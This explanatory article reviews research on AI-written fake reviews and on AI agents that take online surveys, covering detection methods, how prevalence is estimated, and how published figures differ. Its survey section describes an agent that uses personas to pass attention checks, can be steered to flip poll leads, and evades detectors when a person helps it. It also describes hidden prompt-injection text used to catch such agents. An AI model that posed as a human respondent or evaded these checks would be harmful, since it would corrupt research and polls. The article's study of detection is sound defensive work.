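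Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms are using AI more to attack rivals than to praise themselves. Any competitor could have written a fake complaint, whereas the obvious suspect for a fake compliment is the business it praises. The effect was strongest for companies with the fewest and the most reviews. Small companies' average ratings are easy to shift, and the researchers speculate that attacking large companies is profitable even if it diverts only a small fraction of their customers.

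The evidence for this reading is indirect. Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and its filters may catch praise more reliably than criticism, so the fake reviews left in the data would be mostly attacks. The researchers expected AI-written reviews to resemble each other more closely, but they found no significant change in similarity or in the total number of reviews. Only four of the dates involved a new model without a price cut, so an unrelated event in one of those weeks could strongly affect the result. Angry customers who used a new model to write up real grievances would leave the same trace. The study is good evidence that something on Trustpilot changed when models improved, but weaker evidence about who was responsible.

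### Can readers still tell good firms from bad ones?

Fake praise does not always make ratings less useful. Dellarocas (2006), in *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums*, analysed a market in which firms pay to post anonymous praise for themselves. Consumers know this and subtract the exaggeration they expect. The effect on ratings then depends on whether better or worse firms exaggerate more.

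Suppose two firms deserve four stars and three stars. If the better firm adds 0.6 stars through fake reviews and the worse one adds 0.2, their ratings are 4.6 and 3.2, and the gap grows from 1.0 to 1.4. If the worse firm adds 0.6 and the better one 0.2, the ratings are 4.2 and 3.6, and the gap shrinks to 0.6. If the sampling error in the honest averages is about half a star, a gap of 1.4 is fairly easy to distinguish from chance, but a gap of 0.6 could be luck. The fake reviews make the ratings more informative in the first case and less informative in the second.

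Firms can lose in both cases. Consumers who expect exaggeration discount every firm's ratings, even those of honest firms. Each firm therefore has to pay for fakes to avoid looking worse than it is, which Dellarocas calls a "rat race". When honest opinions are precise enough, all firms would be better off if nobody could manipulate ratings. Osborne describes the same pressure on honest Amazon sellers, who may feel tempted to buy reviews because their competitors do.

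Some theory supports the idea that cheaper manipulation favours good firms. *Manipulation for Competition*, by Nian, Qiu and colleagues, presents an economic model in which high-quality manufacturers manipulate less when manipulation costs more. Cheaper text should then make them manipulate more. The seller of a good new product with no reviews also has a reason to buy the first few, much as they would buy advertising.

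However, the economists He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio concluded from Amazon data that sellers buy fake reviews mostly for low-quality products. They found that sellers bought them for many kinds of products, including some with high ratings. But after the sellers stopped buying them, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose significantly, particularly for new products. This suggests that customers had bought something worse than the reviews had led them to expect.

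The five-star limit also means that fake reviews help worse firms more. If two products with 200 ratings each add 40 fake five-star ratings, one that averages 3.5 stars rises to 3.75, but one that averages 4.6 rises only to 4.67. The gap between them shrinks from 1.1 stars to 0.92. Shoppers can't work out the original averages because they don't know how many ratings are fake. Good firms can also ask satisfied customers for honest reviews, which is cheaper than buying fake ones.

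AI text therefore seems more likely to make ratings less informative than to make them more informative, at least on sites that don't require reviewers to buy the product. Attacks on rivals, which Dellarocas's model of self-praise doesn't include, would strengthen this effect if they mainly hit good firms. On sites that require a purchase, AI text lowers the cost of a fake review too little to have much effect on which firms cheat.

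*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson et al., 2023) measured how much fake reviews cost shoppers. In the experiment, 10,000 people in Britain chose among five equally priced products on a site that looked like Amazon. One product was better than the rest, one was worse and three were average. Some participants saw fake positive reviews of the worst product, which made them more likely to choose it. The estimated loss was about 12 cents for every dollar spent.

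A short lesson about fake reviews reduced this loss by 44%, but Osborne argues that awareness campaigns do little against fake reviews. The two may be compatible, because participants received the lesson as part of the experiment, while a public campaign reaches most people long before they shop.

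## Can synthetic reviews be detected, and how common are they?

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can identify fake reviews written by a language model. They first studied genuine Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, which averaged about 30 words and often contained misspellings. They then told OpenAI's model ChatGPT o1 to copy these habits by varying the length of its reviews, using some slang and making about five mistakes in every ten reviews.

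The test used 25 genuine reviews and 25 generated ones. The participants were 288 adults in the UK, recruited to match the population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each read all 50 reviews in random order, alongside information about the product, and imagined checking them for Amazon. They marked each review as real or fake and said how confident they were. They were right 50.8% of the time, about what they would have scored by guessing.

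The participants recognised 35.8% of the generated reviews as fake, but they also called 34.2% of the genuine ones fake, so a verdict of "fake" was almost no evidence that a review was generated. They judged 65% of all the reviews to be real, which fits the truth bias that earlier experiments found. Their average confidence was 67%, and confident people were no more accurate than others. Familiarity with language models did not help, although younger participants did slightly better. Accuracy rose a little over the first 35 reviews and then levelled off at about 51.5%.

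Meng and colleagues gave the same reviews to seven leading models of early 2025, three times each. None was right more than half the time, and on average they caught 9% of the generated reviews. Grok-3 labelled every review real. ChatGPT o1, which had written the generated reviews, labelled only one of them fake in 75 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 caught 31% of them but also rejected 61% of the genuine reviews, so reversing its answers would have made them more accurate.

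People and models made different mistakes. People distrusted praise, so they were better at spotting fakes with high ratings but also rejected many genuine enthusiastic reviews. The models tended to label long reviews as genuine, which helped them classify genuine reviews correctly but led them to miss generated ones. People's distrust of praise may give an advantage to anyone attacking a rival, because fake complaints are harder to spot than fake compliments and it usually takes fewer of them to move an average.

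The study used only 50 reviews from one product category, and a single model wrote all the fakes. The generated reviews were also longer, averaging 66 words to the genuine ones' 36. With only 25 of each, this difference could be chance, but it means the two sets were not perfectly matched. Newer models may be better judges than the seven in the study, though they may also write more convincing reviews. ABC News reports that Balázs Kovács, a professor at Yale, also found that people could not tell AI-written reviews from human ones.

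### Why trained detectors fail on unfamiliar text

The seven models had no special training for the task, and a detector trained on thousands of labelled examples can do far better, at least on text like its examples. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, built a collection of 78,724 generated Google reviews to train and test such detectors. They started from real reviews posted before 2018, so they could be sure people had written them. One model summarised each review in a sentence or two, and another wrote a new review from the summary. They used six models for the writing, with 50 prompts and 117 tones. They also asked the models to make some reviews sound more human, and ran others through a program that swapped words and added typing errors.

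Schäfer and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, to separate the generated reviews from the human ones. They measured its performance with the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

where precision is the share of flagged reviews that really are synthetic. The score is high only if a detector finds most of the synthetic reviews and raises few false alarms. On held-out reviews from the same collection, the detector scored 99.98%. On RAID, a benchmark of AI-generated text from other sources, it scored 41% on film reviews, 36% on news and 30% on posts from the discussion site Reddit.

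New models were not the main cause of this drop. Schäfer and colleagues also tested the detector on reviews by three models not used in its training data, and it still scored at least 99.4%. Some of these reviews were about health apps instead of local businesses. However, all of them were generated from the same kinds of prompts as the training data, whereas the RAID texts were not.

A detector learns any differences between the human and AI-generated text in its training data, including accidental ones that come from how the text was produced. In this collection, the generated reviews had on average about 21 more punctuation marks and 42 more distinct words than the human ones. A seller could probably remove both clues by asking for two plain sentences. The same problem can cause false alarms. A detector that Schäfer and colleagues trained on news articles labelled every Google review as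 AI-written, including all the human ones.

Training on more kinds of text helps. A detector trained on the Google reviews and all three parts of RAID scored above 95% on each of them. But this works only for the kinds of text its developer has collected, and a seller of fake reviews has no reason to share prompts. Real reviews are also often much shorter than the 100 to 300 words requested for the main collection. The original detector did slightly worse on reviews of 20 to 100 words, and Kovács found that short texts may fool some detectors. A review site can therefore learn little from a score of 99.98% about how well a detector would work on its own pages.

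### Which signals survive better text generation?

Investigators can look for signs of a fake review in its text, in the account's activity, and in the network that links reviewers to products.

The text is the easiest part of a review for a seller to change. Pangram Labs, a company that sells an AI detector, told ABC News that AI-written reviews are typically long and highly structured, with clichés such as "game-changer". In *Fake AI Reviews Are Ruining Google. What Can We Do?* (Ellis, 2025), Curtis Boyd warns readers about the phrase "I recently had the privilege of working with". Boyd founded the Transparency Company, which offers a detection tool for Google reviews. Such advice may catch careless sellers, but a careful one can tell the model to avoid these phrases. In Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews?*, Brett Hollenbeck, an economist at the University of California, Los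 Angeles, says that writers of fake reviews in general have a strong financial incentive to get past Amazon's filter, so many methods that analyse the text do not work well.

Better writing does not change account behaviour, which includes an account's age, how often it posts and whether many accounts review the same product within a few days. But some fraudsters do work on their accounts' history. Max Spero, the head of Pangram, told ABC News that many AI-generated Yelp reviews seemed to come from people trying to earn the site's "Elite" badge, which made diners respond more strongly to ratings in Luca's restaurant study. Outsiders also see only part of an account's behaviour. Amazon says they lack "access to data signals that indicate patterns of abuse", which makes Amazon's own claims about fake reviews hard to check.

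Reviewer networks are harder to disguise, because fake reviewers tend to work for more than one seller. In *Detecting Fake Review Buyers Using Network Structure* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and colleagues studied Amazon products whose sellers they had directly observed buying reviews. They looked for clusters of products closely connected by shared reviewers. They argue that sellers cannot easily avoid these clusters, because the clusters result from the economics of the market.

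Products that recruit reviewers from the same small pool are likely to share more of them than unrelated products do. If two unrelated products each have 100 reviewers drawn at random from the 6.1 million in a category, the expected number who reviewed both is 100 × 100/6,100,000, or about 0.002. If 40 of each product's reviewers instead come from the same pool of 2,000 recruits, the expected overlap within that group is 40 × 40/2,000 = 0.8. One shared reviewer could be a coincidence, but dozens of products that all share reviewers with one another are much harder to explain that way. However, real shoppers do not choose products at random, so genuine fans of a brand may also form clusters.

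UCLA Anderson Review describes a wider test on Amazon's entire home and kitchen category, with 65,000 products and 11 million reviews. The method flagged about 1,500 products, or 2.3%. The researchers confirmed that the sellers of a large share of these products were probably buying reviews, but they used their own model to check, which is weaker evidence than direct observation.

*Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali et al., 2026) shows that outsiders can detect fake-review campaigns with public data. The method found 92.2% of the reviewers whom the researchers had independently observed being recruited. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that the researchers had seen in recruitment campaigns on Facebook. Regulators and journalists could use the method without access to a platform's private records.

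This kind of analysis ignores the words in a review, so a language model does not help a seller evade it. The seller would need new accounts for each product, which raises the cost of accounts, and AI text does not change that cost. The method also does not flag honest customers for using a chatbot to polish a review. Sherry He, the lead researcher of the network study, told ABC News that platforms should focus on bad actors' behaviour instead of discouraging legitimate users from using AI.

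Network analysis has little data to use when each account posts only once. If a competitor opens 16 new accounts on a free site and posts one bad review from each, those accounts have no links to other products. The method therefore works best on organised trade in fake reviews on marketplaces such as Amazon, where accounts and purchases are expensive enough that brokers reuse their reviewers.

### From flagged reviews to the true share

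Spero (2025) ran 30,000 reviews through Pangram's detector, which flagged 909 of them. The title, *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, treats the share of flagged reviews as the share of AI-generated ones. The two are equal only if the number of human-written reviews the detector wrongly flags equals the number of AI-generated reviews it misses.

The flagged share, p, has two parts. The detector flags some of the synthetic reviews, which make up a share ε of the total, and wrongly flags some of the rest:

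p = ε × sensitivity + (1 − ε) × false-positive rate

Solving for ε gives the true share:

ε = (p − false-positive rate)/(sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Spero gives no error rates for these reviews. If the detector caught 80% of synthetic reviews, wrongly flagged 2% of human ones, and flagged 3% of all reviews, the true share of synthetic reviews would be (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%. About two thirds of the flagged reviews would be written by humans.

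The answer depends heavily on the false-positive rate, as the table shows for a sensitivity of 80%.

| False-positive rate | True share if the detector flags 3% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8% |
| 0.5% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 1.3% |
| 3% | 0% |

Sensitivity matters less than the false-positive rate. With a false-positive rate of 2%, raising the sensitivity from 60% to 95% only lowers the estimate from 1.7% to 1.1%. A larger sample wouldn't help much, because with 30,000 reviews the sampling error in the flagged share is only about 0.2 percentage points either way, far less than the uncertainty about the false-positive rate.

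Star ratings provide some evidence that Pangram's flags were not all false alarms. Five-star ratings made up 74% of the flagged reviews but 59% of the others, while one-star ratings made up 10% of the flagged reviews and 22% of the others. If the detector had flagged human reviews at random, the two groups would have had similar ratings. However, satisfied customers may write in a way that the detector tends to mistake for AI.

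Researchers can estimate a detector's false-positive rate by running it on reviews written before language models became common, such as the pre-2018 Google reviews that Schäfer and colleagues used. Any of those reviews that the detector flags is a false positive. The old reviews should come from the same site as the new ones and be of similar length, because error rates can vary a lot between kinds of text.

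The correction is unreliable when the detector is poor. The people in the Hidden Persuaders study had a sensitivity of 35.8% and a false-positive rate of 34.2%, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. In an estimate of the true share based on their verdicts, an error of one point in the flagged share would change the result by more than 60 points.

A site can have a good estimate of the total but not know which reviews to delete. Suppose that 3% of reviews are synthetic, and that the detector still catches 80% of synthetic reviews and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. Of 10,000 reviews, 300 are synthetic, and the detector flags 240 of them. It also flags 194 of the 9,700 human reviews, so only 55% of the 434 flagged reviews are synthetic. To make 95% of its flags correct without catching fewer synthetic reviews, the site would have to lower the false-positive rate to about 0.13%.

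False alarms may also affect some customers more than others. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, note that many detectors are biased against people who write in less dominant varieties of a language. Some non-native English speakers also use AI to correct reviews of products they really bought. Deleting every flagged review could therefore silence some real customers.

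### Estimating the share in a whole collection

Researchers can estimate the share of AI-written text in a collection of reviews without judging each review individually. Liang and colleagues developed a method that does this using the words in the whole collection. They applied it to peer reviews of scientific papers, but the principle should carry over to product reviews.

Suppose the word "seamless" appears in 1% of sentences written by customers and 9% of sentences written by a model. If it now appears in 1.4% of the sentences on a review site, the estimated AI share is (1.4 − 1)/(9 − 1), or 5%. This is the same correction as before, with the word used as a very weak detector. With enough sentences, the estimated share can be fairly precise, even though nobody can tell which of the sentences containing "seamless" came from a model.

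Liang and colleagues combined the evidence from many words. They collected peer reviews that they knew people had written and gave a model the same reviewing instructions, so that they had human and AI examples of the same task. They then counted how often each adjective appeared in each set. From these frequencies they calculated P(x), the probability of finding the adjectives of sentence x in human writing, and Q(x), the same probability for AI writing. For a new collection of n sentences, the estimated AI share is the value of α that maximises

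L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]

where the sum runs over all n sentences. A sentence full of adjectives that the model favours makes a larger α more likely, and one with typical human adjectives makes it less likely. Before using the method on new reviews, Liang and colleagues tested it on mixtures in which they knew the true share. Its error on familiar kinds of text was 3.4 times smaller than that of existing detectors, and on unfamiliar kinds 4.6 times smaller.

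"Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale" estimated that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for four AI conferences held after the release of ChatGPT. At one of these conferences, the word "meticulous" had become about 35 times more likely to appear in a sentence. The estimated share was higher for reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, which is consistent with people using AI to save effort. The paper found no significant sign of AI text in reviews for the Nature group of journals.

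Later researchers have mostly used the method on academic writing. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) applies it to scientific papers, and *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) applies it to both papers and peer reviews. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* takes its word frequencies from the abstracts of computer science papers, which may reduce accuracy on peer reviews because they use different language. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) adds a list of words that models favour and excludes any review that contains none of them. This probably reduces false alarms, but it would also miss AI text that avoids those words.

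For product reviews, the human examples could come from the same site before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The main difficulty is that both the human and AI examples go out of date. If people pick up chatbot vocabulary and now use "seamless" in 1.2% of their sentences, the true AI share in the example is 2.6%, not the estimated 5%. If sellers tell their models to write casually and the word appears in only 5% of AI sentences, the true share is 10%. A site would have to update its AI examples regularly, and it could not easily update the human ones because it can no longer be sure that a person wrote a new review. The estimate would also include genuine reviews that customers had polished with AI.

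### What the published figures count

Estimates of the prevalence of fake reviews often seem to disagree because they measure different things. The Transparency Company's *$300 Billion in Estimated Annual Consumer Harm Linked to Fake Reviews* gives a figure for suspicious reviews of local services. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) reports how many reviews Trustpilot removed. Law360's *'Here Is The Revised Review'* covers an estimate by Originality.ai, which sells an AI detector. Meng and colleagues cite a 2023 study from the UK's Department for Business and Trade.

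| Who produced the figure | What it counts | Share | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | Reviews flagged as AI-generated on the front pages of 500 Amazon best-sellers | 3% | Sells the detector |
| Transparency Company | Google reviews of home, legal and medical services that are partly or wholly AI-generated | About 3% | Offers a detection tool |
| Transparency Company | Reviews in the same sample that are highly suspicious or likely fake | Nearly 14% | Offers a detection tool |
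| Originality.ai | AI-written Google reviews of US law firms in early 2025 | 34.4% | Sells the detector |
| Trustpilot | Reviews submitted in 2025 that it removed as fake | 11% | Depends on trust in its reviews |
| Overgoor and colleagues | Verified five-star Amazon reviews with strong signs of organised recruitment | About 12.5% | University researchers |
| UK government | Likely fake product reviews on e-commerce platforms | At least 10% | No product to sell |

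Pangram's figure probably does not apply to Amazon as a whole. Spero told ABC News that some AI-generated reviews had risen to the top of Amazon's results because they were detailed and seemed well thought-out. If so, front pages contain more of them than other pages. The flagged reviews are also not necessarily fake. Amazon had labelled 93% of them as verified purchases, which could mean real customers used a chatbot or sellers refunded recruited buyers.

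The Transparency Company analysed 73 million reviews and was highly confident that 2.3 million were partly or entirely AI-generated, according to ABC News. That share, about 3%, matches Pangram's, but the match is weak support for either figure because the two companies used different software on different sites, and the Transparency Company included reviews that a model only partly wrote. Its sample came only from Google Maps, according to the newsletter The Tynan Files. The company's estimate for all likely fakes is more than four times its count of AI-generated reviews, which suggests that people still wrote most of the fake reviews in the sample.

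The same company claimed that AI-generated reviews had grown by 80% a month since June 2023. At that rate, about a million of the 2.3 million would have appeared in the last month alone, and ten months later the monthly number would be more than 350 million, nearly five times the whole sample. Growth this fast can only start from a low base and cannot last long. Yet Boyd told Ellis in January 2025 that, if the trend continued, AI-assisted reviews could outnumber human-written ones by the end of 2026. Neither Pangram's 3% nor Trustpilot's 11% supports that forecast, although Trustpilot's figure does not measure AI text.

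Originality.ai's much higher figure comes from about 5,000 Google reviews of law firms posted between 2020 and 2025. If these were spread evenly, only a few hundred date from early 2025, so the sampling error could be about five or six percentage points either way. False positives matter less here than for Pangram's figure. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the true share would be about 42%, higher than the published figure. Law firms may also be unusual, since their clients often have complicated experiences to describe and may want help with the wording.

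Trustpilot removed 7.8 million of the 70 million reviews submitted in 2025, up from 4.5 million in 2024, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). It received 61 million reviews in 2024, so the share it removed rose from about 7% to 11%. Removals can rise because there are more fakes or because the site catches more of them, and better detection probably explains at least some of the increase in recent years. TechInformed's *Trustpilot tackles review bombing with AI* reports that improved systems raised automatic removals by 53% in 2024.

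Trustpilot's published removal rate of 11% is also a poor guide to how many fakes readers still see, because it is consistent with very different detection rates. If Trustpilot catches 90% of fakes and wrongly removes 2% of genuine reviews, then fakes were about 10% of submissions and make up about 1% of what remains. If it catches only 60% and wrongly removes 1%, fakes were about 17% of submissions and still make up nearly 8% of the reviews on the site.

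Some fake reviews get through on review sites. The British consumer organisation Which? set up a fake business on Google and bought reviews for it (*Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews*). The reviews appeared even though Google had said it scans every review before publication. Trustpilot has a commercial reason to present its remaining reviews as reliable, because it sells businesses tools to help them show up in AI search (Trustpilot, 2026), and those tools are worth more if people trust its data. In March 2026, Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million over the authenticity and representativeness of its reviews. Trustpilot disputes the findings and said it would appeal.

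Overgoor and colleagues don't sell a detector, but their estimate also needs correcting for false alarms. Their method finds 92.2% of known recruited reviewers. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of genuine reviews, the true share would be about 8.6% instead of 12.5%. Their estimate mostly covers real people who bought real products, so it doesn't measure how many of them used AI to write the review.

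Every estimate of fake reviews in the table is below 30%, the share of all online reviews widely claimed to be fake. The table's only figure above 30% counts AI-written reviews of law firms, some of which may come from real clients. A single percentage for the whole internet would be of little use to a buyer anyway, because the share of fakes depends on whether a site requires a purchase, how much sellers gain from a better rating and how many fakes the site removes before anyone reads them.

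## How many online survey answers now come from AI?

Researchers can look for AI more directly in surveys than in reviews because they write the questionnaire. They can add questions designed to catch AI and record how each respondent types. Published estimates for paid online surveys still range from under 1% of respondents to more than 80%, mainly because the studies used different recruitment platforms and counted different things as AI use.

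### An agent with a persona and a memory

The current debate started in November 2025, when Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) describing a survey-taking agent he had built. The article later won the journal's Cozzarelli Prize, an annual award for scientific excellence, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026).

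One part of the agent reads the survey page and enters the answers, and the other part, OpenAI's o4-mini language model, chooses them. For each survey, Westwood gave the model a persona with an age, sex, race, education, income, home state and party, drawn at random using census figures. The model also received its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent with them. One 88-year-old persona reported having three children but spending no time at children's sports events, because the children had grown up. Reported rent rose with income, from $591 a month in the lowest bracket to $2,154 in the highest.

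Survey companies try to catch careless respondents with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose "disagree" for the third item in a list. Westwood tested the agent on 20 checks from published research, 300 times each. It failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Researchers designed these checks to catch distracted people and simple scripts, but a language model can easily follow a written instruction, so passing one no longer shows that whoever read the question is a person.

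A reverse shibboleth is a task that is easy for a language model but very hard for most people, such as quoting part of the US Constitution word for word. A respondent who completes it is probably a machine. Westwood's agent declined 97.7% of these tasks, but some of its other answers could have given it away. It named 75% of US state capitals correctly, which is unrealistically many for a typical respondent. It also never agreed with two statements in a questionnaire about appetite for chaos, probably because of the model's safety training.

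Adding one sentence to the agent's instructions changed its answers. It named China as America's main military rival in 86.3% of trials, but in only 11.7% after Westwood told it never to answer negatively about China. Similar instructions moved the Republican share in a question about the 2028 presidential election from 38.3% to either 97.3% or 1%. The personas' stated party affiliations hardly changed, so a pollster who checked only the sample's mix of Democrats and Republicans would have seen nothing wrong.

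Westwood also calculated how many biased answers it would take to change which candidate led in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls had 1,599 respondents on average. Adding 10 to 52 answers would have been enough, depending on the poll, or about 0.6% to 3% of an average sample. He estimated that 55 to 97 answers would have pushed the new lead outside the margin of error, but he seems to have used the margin that pollsters publish for one candidate's share. The margin on a lead is about twice as wide, so a statistically clear reversal would take more answers.

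The agent did not enter any of these polls. Westwood notes that an attacker would need accounts on a survey panel, and that the panel would have to select those accounts for the poll. To save time, he ran the 6,000 trials without the part of the agent that fills in web pages, so they tested only its answers. He showed separately that the agent could complete a survey.

### Can an agent survive in a managed panel?

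Rothschild and colleagues object that completing one survey is much easier than staying undetected in a managed panel. Companies that recruit paid research participants, such as Prolific and CloudResearch, track each member's identity, behaviour and device over time, and look for groups of accounts that act alike. An agent would have to build a credible history under these checks and keep passing them in every new survey. Westwood did not test whether his agent could do this. Litman of CloudResearch made the same point to the Association for Psychological Science, comparing Westwood's experiment to taking money from a piggy bank rather than a bank vault.

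Panel companies know much more than outsiders about what happens on their platforms, but they have a business to protect. One of Rothschild's co-authors works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise the company. PNAS rejected their reply in May 2026, and they published it themselves.

Westwood accepts part of the objection. He wrote that he doesn't believe synthetic respondents dominate online panels, and he told the Association for Psychological Science that people rushing through surveys for the reward are probably still the most common form of fraud. But he argues that if a government professor can build such an agent, a larger group working for profit can certainly do so. Litman's own research also weakens the comparison with a vault, at least for Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). He found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk workers' identification numbers, and someone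 who can buy an established account doesn't need to build up its history.

*Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, 2026) extended the question from surveys to behavioural studies. In February 2026, Westwood and Samuel Frederick replied in the same issue of PNAS that AI contamination was "real and substantial". Their field data came from an audit of one platform, in which they used typing speed and pasting as signs of AI.

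Rothschild and colleagues wrote their reply a few days later, partly in response to this audit. They complain that the audit omits the questionnaire, the sampling procedure and the steps of the analysis. They also think its rate is too high, because they see no sign that Westwood and Frederick first used the established methods for discouraging and detecting AI help. The audit also relies on fast typing and pasted text, which cannot show whether a person asked a chatbot for help with one answer or sent an agent to take the whole survey. It is therefore better evidence of AI use in general than of agents like Westwood's.

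### Twelve tests on seven platforms

Zhang and colleagues published a more thorough study in PNAS in October 2026. They put 12 tests for detecting AI into one survey and gave it to 893 respondents on seven platforms. They also gave it to 211 people in person, with research assistants present, to measure how often each test wrongly flags a human.

Five of the tests worked well. Fewer than 2% of the people tested in person failed each one, compared with more than 40% of the commercial agents. The other seven were of little use because agents passed some of them almost every time and more than 16% of the people failed the others. Without the in-person comparison, a researcher using one of the tests that people often failed might have mistaken those people for AI.

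The most effective test measured typing, including speed, rhythm, keystroke count and pasting patterns. The second was a reverse shibboleth with several parts. Two others used prompt injection, hiding an instruction in transparent text that a person cannot see. An agent that reads the underlying page may follow the instruction and give an unlikely answer. The fifth was reCAPTCHA, a Google tool that scores visitors on their behaviour and past activity.

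These five tests work because AI completes the task differently from people or can do more than people can, so none of them requires AI to be worse at anything. *Survey-taking AI tools surpass human abilities* (Panizza, Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek, 2026) similarly recommends tests that exploit the limits of human reasoning instead of the weaknesses of AI. Such tests should stay useful longer than puzzles that current models get wrong, since a new model may solve those.

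The typing test alone caught every commercial agent that had simple instructions. It also caught agents that used an expanded version of Westwood's instructions without human help, and six agents that experts designed without seeing the survey. Agents evaded detection more often when a person helped them. With that help, ChatGPT Atlas avoided detection about a third of the time, although a flaw in the survey's design may have contributed.

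This largely reconciles the study with Westwood's, because his 6,000 trials did not measure typing. But Zhang and colleagues did not test his complete agent. They could use his instructions, but to prevent misuse he had withheld the programs that imitate a person entering data, including typing.

The table shows how many respondents failed on each platform. The last column applies the earlier correction for false positives, using a false-positive rate of 2.4% and assuming that the tests catch every agent.

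| Platform | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of the five tests | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% | 4% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% | 6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% | 9% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% | 10% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% | 12% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 18% |
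| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% | 40% |

Correcting for false positives matters most for the platforms with the lowest estimates. The false-positive rate of 2.4% is based on only five false positives, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 5%. At 5%, the estimate would fall from 4% to 1% for Prolific, but only from 40% to 38% for MTurk. The failure rate on Prolific did not differ significantly from the rate in person.

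The false-positive rate may also be higher online than in person. People at home can look up an answer or paste in text with no research assistant watching, and they might fail a test by doing so. But the tests would also miss agents that are good enough to pass them. If they caught only two thirds of agents, as they did when a person helped Atlas, the estimate would rise to 6% for Prolific and 60% for MTurk. Zhang and colleagues think it is unlikely that many agents went undetected. Their tests caught every agent built by an expert who did not know the tests. The designer of the one agent that escaped did know them, and that agent was too slow and expensive to make money. The platforms with low rates also seem to have sign-up procedures that prevent anyone from launching agents in large numbers.

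The typing test may give a better idea of how many respondents were agents working alone. It caught every agent that worked alone except the one whose designer knew the tests in advance, and nobody who took it in person failed. Only three of the 200 Prolific respondents failed it. Most other Prolific respondents who failed a test typed normally but followed a hidden instruction. An agent that imitates typing well could do this, but so could a person who copied the page, including its hidden text, into a chatbot and typed out the reply. On MTurk, 37 of the 41 flagged respondents failed the typing test.

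The worst figure in the table comes from MTurk. Many researchers had already left that marketplace before it announced that it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, and new researchers can no longer join.

### AI answers to a question about AI

Respondents to the same survey rated how ethical it is to use AI in surveys. Overall, those who failed an AI test gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. Removing the flagged respondents lowered the MTurk average from 2.33 to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the average among people tested in person. Without this step, a researcher would have concluded that MTurk workers are much more tolerant of AI than other people, when most of the difference came from answers that may not have been their own.

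This is direct evidence that suspected AI answers can bias a measure of attitudes to AI. The size of the bias depends heavily on the platform. If 6% of a sample fails the tests, as on Prolific, and those respondents rate AI use 1.43 points higher than the rest, they raise the average by less than 0.1 points.

AI may not have caused the whole difference on MTurk. Flagged respondents there gave an average rating of about 3.9, which implies an average of only about 1.8 for those flagged on the other platforms. One likely reason is that more of the flagged respondents on better platforms were real people. According to the corrected estimates, nearly 40% of those flagged on Prolific were false positives, compared with under 4% on MTurk. But some flagged MTurk respondents may also have been people who agree with almost anything. Litman's studies of poor-quality MTurk accounts found that their owners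 said yes more often than no, perhaps to qualify for more surveys. Someone like this who also pasted in chatbot text could both fail an AI test and give AI a high rating.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found similar evidence when they surveyed 250 people on Prolific and MTurk about drones that collect personal data. In their main analysis, they flagged 46 participants as probable AI users. These participants were more comfortable than the others with a drone capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less likely to support strict rules on the use of data. Their answers differed significantly on six of the nine multiple-choice opinion questions. A company that used such a survey to choose privacy safeguards might underestimate how strong its customers want them to be.

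Here too, the opinions may not have come from a model. Only 67% of the flagged participants correctly answered a simple question about a paragraph they had just been shown, compared with 91% of the others. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered the same question correctly when Xu and Malkin tested them. The researchers suspect that some participants used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading. If so, deleting only the AI-written text would leave careless ratings in the data.

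The written answers also differed. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 chose a scientist or technologist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other participants. The others most often chose a friend or relative, including some who had died. When asked how drone operators should handle their data, the suspected AI users typically mentioned four themes and the others only one. But the others were nearly three times as likely to say they wanted the data deleted, which was their clearest request. A product team could easily mistake the suspected AI users' longer answers for more thoughtful feedback.

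### Why the published rates differ

Xu and Malkin counted anyone who seemed to have used AI for at least one written answer, even if only to correct the grammar. Their evidence was repeated copying and pasting, or the participant's own admission. By this measure, 8% of Prolific participants and 83.7% of MTurk participants used AI in the basic version of the survey. Each group had only about 50 people, so the figures are imprecise, and the 8% represents four people. They collected the data in July and August 2025, before agents that can operate a browser were widely available, and they do not believe that any participant used one.

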